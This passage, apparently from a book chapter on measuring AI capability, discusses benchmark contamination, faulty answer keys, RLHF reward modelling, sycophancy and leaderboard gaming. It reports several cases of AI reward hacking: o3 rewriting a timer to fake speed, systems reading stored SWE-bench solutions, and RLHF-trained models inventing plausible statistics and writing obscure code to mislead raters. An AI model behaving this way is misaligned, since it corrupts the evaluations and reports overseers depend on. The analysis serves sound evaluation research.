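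Researchers can look for score inflation across the country by comparing each state's official test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils, with few consequences for schools. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* reports considerable score inflation in several states. The most recent estimate, from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), is fairly modest. Between 2009 and 2024, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores in each two-year period. That would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation over ten years, though inflation may not explain the whole difference because the tests also differ in content.

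The same study estimates a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between true two-year changes on the state tests and on NAEP, so states that improved more on their own test generally improved more on the independent one too. An inflated score can still be informative if the amount of inflation is roughly known. NAEP's small samples make its short-term trends noisy, and Reardon and colleagues find that a suitably adjusted state result can sometimes predict the true NAEP trend better than the observed NAEP result does.

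### Higher marks without better reasoning

Pupils can learn a subject and get higher exam scores without becoming more generally intelligent. In *Cognitive Skills, Student Achievement Tests, and Schools*, Finn and colleagues (2014) compared the state exam results of 1,367 eighth-grade pupils in Boston with their scores on tests of working memory, mental speed and fluid reasoning. Pupils with better cognitive skills got better exam marks, so in this sense the exam was a reasonable proxy for those skills.

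The school a pupil attended accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in maths marks and 24 per cent in English, but less than 3 per cent of the variation in cognitive skills. Different kinds of pupils go to different schools, so these figures alone can't show what effect the schools had. Some charter schools (publicly funded schools that run independently) had more applicants than places and offered places by lottery, so pupils who won an offer were comparable with those who lost. Comparing the two groups showed that attending these schools raised maths marks but had no effect on cognitive skills.

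Finn and colleagues compared different schools, not more schooling with less, so their finding is consistent with the evidence that extra years of school raise IQ scores. The charter schools also did their job, since a pupil who has learned algebra has learned what a maths exam is supposed to certify. But somebody who wanted better reasoning, and used exam results to decide which schools to copy, would get pupils who were better at maths and reasoned about as well as before.

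### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Developers of language models have often reported results on professional exams, most famously the American bar exam. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) explains that most applicants need at least seven years of higher education before they can take it, then spend weeks or months preparing. About one in five still fail the first time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got 50.3 per cent on a practice version of the multiple-choice section, where guessing would get 25 per cent. It earned passing marks in two subjects, evidence and torts, and the paper predicted that a language model would soon pass the whole section.

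In March 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 had scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam. OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 had placed "around the top 10% of test-takers" (Tech Brew, 2024).

That ranking depended on who the other test-takers were. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4 ranks near the 90th percentile when compared with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many February test-takers are retaking the exam after failing it in July, so the group scores much lower than candidates in general.

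| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile on the whole exam | Percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | not given |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites an earlier version of Martínez's paper and places GPT-4 at the 45th percentile among qualified lawyers. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez's view that the most accurate comparison is with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the question is how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but had doubts about how the original researchers had marked the essays.

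GPT-4 still passed, whichever group is the right one, but it is harder to tell what else it could do. A law graduate who passes the bar has usually spent three years reading cases and arguing about them, so clients can reasonably assume that the graduate can look up a precedent. Language models of that period often invented precedents, and in 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers for filing a document that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Someone who knew only the exam result would not have expected this, because very few people who pass the bar habitually invent cases.

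GPT-4 might also have seen the questions before. According to its technical report, OpenAI looked for exam questions in the training data, scored GPT-4 with and without those it found, and reported the lower score. *Caveat Lector* (2024) therefore seems too harsh when it argues that OpenAI's documentation doesn't mention whether anybody checked, and that we have to assume GPT-4 had seen every previous bar exam question along with the answer. However, the search looked for matching strings of 50 characters, so it could easily miss reworded or translated questions.

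### Contamination and practice

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, but they can write a new exam similar to the old one and see whether a model does worse on it, much as Koretz and colleagues did with pupils.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They started from GSM8k, a widely used public set of school maths problems, such as working out how many apples are left after several purchases and meals. People then wrote a new set, GSM1k, of more than a thousand problems of similar style and difficulty, which the researchers did not publish. A model that has learned to solve such problems should do about equally well on both sets.

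Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems than on GSM8k, and in several model families the gap appeared at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of the GSM8k problems also tended to have larger gaps. This suggests that contamination was one of the causes, since models often assign higher probability to text they were trained on.

But the most capable models showed little or no gap, and even the worst affected could solve many problems they couldn't have seen. If a model's score falls from 80 per cent on the public test to 72 on new problems, most of its score was genuine. The gap matters more when comparing models. Another model that scores 76 on both would look weaker on the public test, although it is better at new problems.

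As with the ARC puzzles, comparing a model's scores on GSM8k and GSM1k can't detect practice on imitations, because such practice would raise both scores alike. This may also be why the pupils in Koretz's district did equally well on both versions of Test B. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call such practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). Newer models had scored higher than older ones trained with similar amounts of computation. When the researchers gave both groups the same extra training on relevant material before testing them, this advantage largely disappeared, which suggests that the older models had lacked practice more than ability.

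Some studies deliberately train models on exam questions, as *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* does with multiple-choice questions from the bar exam. The researchers first tested the models without this training, partly to see whether they had already encountered the questions. A score close to guessing would suggest that they had not, but a high score would be ambiguous, because a model might remember the questions or might know the law.

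### Faults in the questions

The exams discussed so far have been sound, but many exams for AI systems contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from software projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the new code works. "Verified" means that human programmers had already reviewed the problems.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a description might ask for a function that removes duplicate entries, while the hidden test requires a function name that the description never mentions, so a programmer could write a correct solution and still fail.

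The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the audited problems, which were not a random sample of the benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. A perfect programmer might therefore score only about 84 per cent, or somewhat more with lucky guesses about what the tests required. A model that had seen the original solutions in training could score higher, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of them. Among the best models, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

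OpenAI's models compete on this benchmark, so the company has an interest in blaming the tests for their failures. But this sort of claim is fairly easy to check, because anybody can read a test and see whether it rejects a correct solution. A later OpenAI audit found that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder alternative, were broken too.

Test questions can contain errors even in mathematics, where having one correct answer per problem should make errors easier to avoid. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, the set of very difficult mathematics problems it runs. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Some take an expert days to solve, so few people can check the answer key.

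An error in an exam's answer key does more harm when the exam is used to train a model than when it is used to test one. In a test, a model that finds the right answer loses a mark. In reinforcement learning, the error also makes the model less likely to give that answer again, and it rewards any attempt that makes the same mistake as the examiner.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025, is an academic exam intended to be too hard for the models of the time. Specialists around the world contributed questions on subjects ranging from ancient languages to hummingbird anatomy, and the final version has about 2,500 questions. At launch, GPT-4o got about 3 per cent right and o1 about 9 per cent.

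The organisers produced these low scores by design. They tried every proposed question on several leading models and rejected those that the models could answer. If a teacher gave a pupil a thousand questions and then set an exam using only the ones the pupil got wrong, the pupil would score close to zero on it, whether the original mark was 10 per cent or 90. The launch scores therefore don't measure how far the models were behind the experts, or what share of expert-level questions they could answer.

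Keeping only the questions that models get wrong also increases the proportion with errors in the answer key. Suppose that specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer in the key, and that models can solve 80 per cent of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and leaves 190. It keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent. Expert review removes some of these, but evidently not all. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated that about 29 per cent of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research.

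Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen quickly. Google reported 37.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 44.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later, both without web search or other tools. Some of the rise must come from real learning or better reasoning, because newer models also improved on other difficult exams over the same period. But most of the questions are public and people have discussed some of them online, so models may have seen them in training. The organisers kept a private set of questions to detect overfitting. Some of the answer keys are also wrong, so as scores approach the share of questions with correct keys, further gains will be weaker evidence of knowledge.

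### How to count a cheat

Many AI exams now give the system a computer and a long task instead of a question, which creates new ways to cheat. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, had instead rewritten the timer so that any program would appear fast. Later that year, people examining the coding benchmark SWE-bench found that some systems had looked through the project's stored history, which still contained the official solution.

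An examiner who catches a pupil with a crib sheet gives a mark of zero. It's less obvious how to score a model that attempts an eight-hour task ten times, solves it honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times.

| How the examiner treats cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As a failure | 4 out of 10, or 40% |
| As if the attempt had not happened | 4 out of 7, or 57% |
| As a success | 7 out of 10, or 70% |

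The difference matters a great deal for METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The eight-hour task is beyond this model's horizon on the strict count, but within it on the other two counts. In June 2026 METR put the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating, and did not consider the figures robust.

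Someone who wants to give the model work should probably use the strict count, because a faked result is no use to them and may be worse than an honest failure. But the strict count may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated seems like a fair compromise only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could solve and tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving them out overstates its ability.

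Counting undetected cheats as successes is unsafe in training because it will make cheating more common, and the score will rise as cheating increases.

### What a hard exam can still tell us

Most of these faults are avoidable. In *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16 per cent came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to support comparisons between models. If a model can answer 70 per cent of a certain kind of question, its score on an exam of 200 such questions will typically be about 3 percentage points too high or too low by chance, so a 2-point lead over another model is weak evidence that it is better.

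Bean and colleagues also criticise the habit of choosing questions because they are easy to obtain. They give the example of a school mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score won't show how the model copes with awkward numbers. This hardly matters for pupils, because anyone who can solve the problems can also do long multiplication. But the competition may be a poor sample of what developers want to know about a model.

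Better questions would leave less room for tricks, though developers could still train towards the exam. A hard exam with unpublished questions is still a good way to tell strong systems from weak ones. When Epoch introduced the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set of 43, missing one problem. The correction means the two scores aren't quite comparable, but wrong answer keys and the removal of seven problems can't explain most of the rise. Guessing can't either, since the answers are usually large numbers or complicated expressions.

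Some suspicion is reasonable because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch has withheld some from the company as a check. A system that misses only one problem in the whole set must also have solved nearly all of the withheld ones.

The best evidence that such scores reflect real mathematical ability comes from outside the exam. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include claimed solutions to open problems, and many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. This model was different from Astra, so its work doesn't directly confirm Astra's score. But a model can't have memorised the solution to a problem nobody had solved, and a proof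 that passes the Lean checker doesn't depend on an examiner's answer key. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

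## Human preference ratings and what happens when models are trained on them

Most tasks people give language models have no answer key or proof checker. A letter of condolence, for example, has no single correct version, but almost anyone can read two letters and say which is better. Developers use such judgements in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This gives them a fitness function for nearly any task, but it only predicts which answers people will approve of.

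### From a choice to a reward

The usual method has four steps:

1. The developer gives a request to a model that already writes fluent text, and collects two answers.
2. A person reads both answers and picks the better one.
3. After many thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a number that predicts which answers people will pick.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

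The reward model replaces human judges in the last step because paying people to judge every attempt would cost too much (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*).

The third step needs a rule that turns choices into numbers. Developers normally use the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

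Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training the reward model means looking for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. When there are only two answers, the best fit is simply

r(A) − r(B) = ln(share who prefer A ÷ share who prefer B)

Suppose a user says the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for more details. One answer agrees and gives details, while another explains that the claim is false. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the agreeable answer, its reward is higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Collecting a million more choices would only make this estimate more precise, because the formula doesn't include whether an answer is true.

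With the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, training in the last step maximises

average reward − λ × drift

Drift, or the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability ÷ original probability) over the trained model's answers. The developer chooses λ, and a larger value keeps the model closer to the original. The best possible result under this rule multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward ÷ λ), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

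Suppose the original model gave the correct answer about the Great Wall two-thirds of the time and the agreeable one a third of the time. After training with λ at 1, it would give the agreeable answer 43 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.1, it would do so about 97 per cent of the time, even though four raters in ten preferred the correct answer.

### What raters can check

Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater approves of it, and what the reward model predicts. Developers usually want correctness, but in practice they can train only on the prediction. That prediction estimates the approval of particular people who had limited time to decide.

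In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, raters had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage of several thousand words. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been wrong half the time. The raters were wrong 41 to 43 per cent of the time, even before the model had any training on preferences. They were native English speakers with experience of this kind of reading, and the researchers paid them twice as much for a correct judgement. The answer key also came from people, but three to five of them judged each question, with no time limit.

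When raters can't check an answer properly, they may judge it by its tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this by instructing language models to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers, who didn't see these instructions, then marked the factual errors in the answers. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves, across five writing styles.

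| Tone of the answers | Share in which crowdworkers saw a factual error | Share in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers, who had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, noticed errors in them less than a third as often. The cautious answers were probably more accurate because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' own checks are imperfect, since they knew what they were looking for and checked only about sixty answers in each tone. Still, the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent is too large to attribute to chance.

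Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality also correlated at 0.68 across all the answers, perhaps partly because good answers may seem more assertive. Raters also preferred longer answers, up to the point where the answers began to repeat themselves. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall mark the most, and a factual error lowered it much less.

Raters also struggle to judge one fault separately from another. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the model had written for a different request. Raters correctly gave these low marks for relevance, but they also rated them less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. A developer who asks for separate marks on accuracy, relevance and style may therefore get three marks that all reflect the rater's first impression.

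### Raters who disagree

Besides making factual mistakes, raters can want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a grant for low-income students. Training the chatbot with a reward model based on their choices would make it mention the grant less often, even though some students badly need it.

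For example, suppose that 80 out of 100 students are well off. Advice on essays is worth 1 point to every student, while information about the grant is worth 10 points to each of the 20 who aren't well off and nothing to the other 80. The grant information is worth 200 points in total and the essay advice 100, but a choice between two answers doesn't record how much the rater cares. Since 80 per cent of students choose the essay advice, its reward is higher by ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39.

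With more than two answers, fitting a single reward to people who disagree amounts to holding an election. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by a rule known as the Borda count, as long as raters compare every pair equally often. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the others. This can give surprising results. Suppose the developer adds a blunt version of the correct answer about the Great Wall, and the raters fall into two groups:

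| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Agreeable and wrong | Correct and polite | Correct and blunt |
| 40% | Correct and polite | Correct and blunt | Agreeable and wrong |

The wrong answer beats each of the others with 60 per cent of the vote, for an average of 60. The polite correct answer gets 40 per cent against the wrong one and 100 per cent against the blunt one, for an average of 70. It now comes first, with a reward about 0.3 higher than the wrong answer's. The ranking changed because the developer added an unpopular third answer, even though people's preferences between these two stayed the same.

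The majority could make the wrong answer win again by falsely claiming to like the blunt answer better than the polite one. The polite answer's average would then fall to 40, below the wrong answer's 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences. Most paid raters probably don't care enough to do this, but people with a political or commercial interest in a model's answers might.

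One proposed reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that people disagree. Researchers tested it on a collection of ratings in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no record of which was which, and it detected the conflict. Penalising answers with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to break its rules. But the developer still has to decide how large that penalty should be, and so how much to weigh one group's wishes against another's.

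### Optimising against a reward model

A reward model also makes its own mistakes when predicting what raters will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, three researchers at OpenAI measured what happens when training exploits those mistakes. They needed far more judgements than people could supply, so they replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and most of these judgements were used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised answers to score well on one of the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored them.

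They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The other way was reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's own score kept going up. These curves fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the drift from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the errors reduce it later. For best-of-n, the gold score is highest when d = α ÷ (2β).

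With made-up constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives these results:

| Number of answers to pick from | Drift | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

In this example, picking the best of 60,000 answers is hardly better than picking the best of four. The researchers chose the form of the real curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for 60,000.

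Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. When a larger model wrote the answers, optimisation improved them less because they were better to begin with, and the gold score peaked at almost the same drift. Penalising drift had the same effect as stopping the training early, and gave no better gold score for a given amount of drift. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

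Independent, normally distributed errors in the scores can't explain the fall, because they would only shrink the gains from stricter selection. So the optimised answers must have had systematic flaws that the small model failed to penalise.

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the raters' choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgments. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

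Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data would help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is so slow that, if the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, a developer would need a trillion comparisons to double the gain from 1,000. For the smallest reward model, the plain logarithm, which also grows slowly, fitted almost as well. The results were similar when they added noise that reversed about a third of the judgements. They haven't tested the rule with human raters or by actually training a model.

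All three studies used another model's judgments as the ground truth. They show how far a reward model can depart from the judge it imitates, but they can't show whether a human judge would have been right.

### More approval, but no more correct answers

Wen and colleagues tested human raters on two kinds of task with known answers, the reading questions and a set of programming problems. For the programming problems, raters had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. They judged answers to 250 questions of each kind from a model before and after training on preferences, without knowing which version had written each answer.

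For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on public votes from the website Chatbot Arena and the other on human judgements of this task. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because their raters typically wrote only two or three simple tests. The correlation between this crude reward and a human rater's judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two human raters.

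| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

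Raters approved of more answers after training, but the share of correct answers hardly changed in any of the three cases. In the second row, the raters became less accurate than a coin toss. The raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become careless.

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. The untrained reading model also made up evidence, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and the model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, it made up plausible statistics and stuck to its argument. The trained programming model wrote code too tangled to read easily, so raters had to rely on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. In one example, the rater accepted the trained model's program, which passed only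 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, and rejected the untrained model's, which passed 58.3 per cent.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward. These models gave more correct answers and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and are now old. A stronger model would answer more of these questions correctly, leaving fewer errors for people to miss, but its remaining errors might be harder to spot. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger. It also covers only two tasks. The time limits were strict, but they may have allowed more time than is usual in practice, since Wen and colleagues note that much public feedback comes from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on it.

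### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, as in the agreeable answer about the Great Wall. Raters may reward it because they can't tell that the answer is wrong, or because they enjoy being agreed with. According to Hosking and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that optimising models for people's preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy. Hosking and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger models were more sycophantic than smaller ones, so greater ability doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy.

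The best-known case outside a laboratory involved GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

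The update did well on OpenAI's standard pre-release tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. The company has since called this the wrong decision, added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over such impressions even when the numbers are good.

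OpenAI made several changes at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. But the trial clearly had the same fault as the reward, because both measured what users liked. A model that had learned to please users would therefore pass the trial.

The ratings still carried some information. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. A user who has just run a broken program or followed a bad recipe knows more about the answer than a paid rater does. Praise from a user whom the answer agrees with is much weaker evidence that the answer is good.

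### Public votes on Arena

The public votes in Wen and colleagues' experiment came from Arena, a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning the models' names. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

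The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry formula again, on the scale that chess players use:

P(voters prefer model A to model B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

The gap is A's rating minus B's. A model that wins 60 per cent of its votes against another is about 70 points ahead, and one that wins 64 per cent is 100 points ahead. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the list. The site shows highly rated models more often, and reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the ratings.

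A test of general intelligence needs new problems, and Arena provides them better than most exams do because visitors keep bringing new requests. But these visitors also decide which requests to bring and what counts as a good answer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may fit their models to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site.

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard. Users were confused because they didn't find it better than models ranked below it, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered a different version from the one it had released to the public. The operators said that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They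 published more than 2,000 of the customized model's contests and added the public version to the leaderboard.

The customised version was better at winning votes, so its rating accurately described what voters preferred. It would have been a mistake to treat that rating as a measure of ability, or to apply it to a different model with a similar name.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) complained more broadly that companies could test several private versions of a model on the site, keep the best and never publish the scores of the rest. One company had tested 27. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The paper also reports large gains from testing even a few versions on the real site.

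LMArena's operators disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions, which determined the size of the gain. They estimated that a company testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would gain only about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. They also said that, under a policy they had published in March 2024, any company could test as many versions as the site had room for.

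The operators' estimate of the effect of luck looks about right. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, random error in a rating has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high. For choosing the best of ten versions to add 100 points, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. Identical models with thousands of votes each would vary much less, so most of such a gain would have to come from real differences between the versions.

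A version can win more votes by being chattier or more flattering, so the operators are wrong to conclude that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model. Willison was disappointed with their first response, which he thought skipped over the incentive for companies to submit dozens of versions and publish only the winner. The current policy still lets companies test several versions, but marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. The new votes remove the element of luck but not the effect of whatever the company did to please voters.

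### Persuasive models and human judges

A model can win a rater's approval by persuading them as well as by pleasing them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion contest, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their subjects, research them beforehand, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses. They were also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

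The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information more quickly. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

The people in these experiments were deciding what to believe or whether to donate, not marking answers as right or wrong. Being persuaded also doesn't mean they were misled, since a large amount of accurate information is a good reason to change one's mind. But a rater who has three minutes to judge a long answer gets just as much information and has even less chance to check it. If a model can persuade people better than a champion debater can, a rater finding its answer convincing is weak evidence that the answer is correct. As models improve, this evidence may get weaker on the questions that raters can't answer for themselves, which is where developers need it most.

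One possible remedy is to have a second model argue the other side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) had language models debate subjective questions in front of a judge. Its results support the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage. By the paper's own account, the findings are preliminary, and it is an open question whether they will hold for highly capable AI. Subjective questions also have no answer key, so the experiment can't show how often a judge would reach the truth.

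### What ratings are good for

The critics of preference ratings don't want to abolish them. Smith, Ermis and colleagues, who argued against Arena's private testing, say that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if done right. Hosking and colleagues found that overall marks reflected six of the ten kinds of error they examined. The other four occurred in under 1 per cent of answers, too rarely to have had much effect on the marks.

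Ratings also measure qualities that no exam covers, such as whether an explanation was clear or a joke was funny. Only a reader can judge these, so the reader's approval is close to being the target itself. These qualities matter because a general intelligence that nobody could understand or bear to talk to would be of little use to most people. Approval becomes unreliable when a developer uses it as a proxy for something the rater hasn't checked.

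Better raters would reduce the problem. Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained people with a good reason to be accurate, or several raters for each answer and a careful method of combining their verdicts. The answer key for the reading questions shows that this can work, since several people produced it with as much time as they wanted. But it is expensive, because someone who needs an hour to check an answer will produce eight judgements a day, and Aouad and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model's improvement slows down badly even with hundreds of thousands of judgements.

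AI systems could also help raters directly, by splitting a long task into parts, writing test cases for a program or pointing out flaws in an answer. Wen and colleagues list several such methods, but observe that most studies haven't tested whether the methods catch subtle, misleading errors. They also tried to detect errors automatically, with a method that examines a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on models that had learned to mislead raters without researchers intending it.

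When a task has a checkable result, developers can skip the rater and reward correct answers or working programs. Wen and colleagues' models improved when trained this way. But a program can pass a weak set of tests without being correct, and this method doesn't work for tasks without a checkable result, such as writing a condolence letter. OpenAI mixes rewards to try to get information from both raters and automatic checks, though the GPT-4o update shows how a new reward can upset the balance.

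Hosking and colleagues also suggest measuring how useful an answer is under real conditions. Somebody who asks for a recipe, for instance, could rate it after eating the meal rather than after reading the recipe. A confident tone would then no longer help a recipe that left out a necessary ingredient, such as yeast. However, many users would never come back to vote, and those who did might be unusually pleased or annoyed.

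## Combining many tests into one score

Every test and rating has faults, so an obvious response is to combine the results of many. This works best if their errors are independent. A composite score also needs a rule for how much each test counts. Some researchers choose the weights based on what they think general intelligence includes, and others calculate them from how the scores of many systems vary together.

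### Ten domains at 10 per cent each

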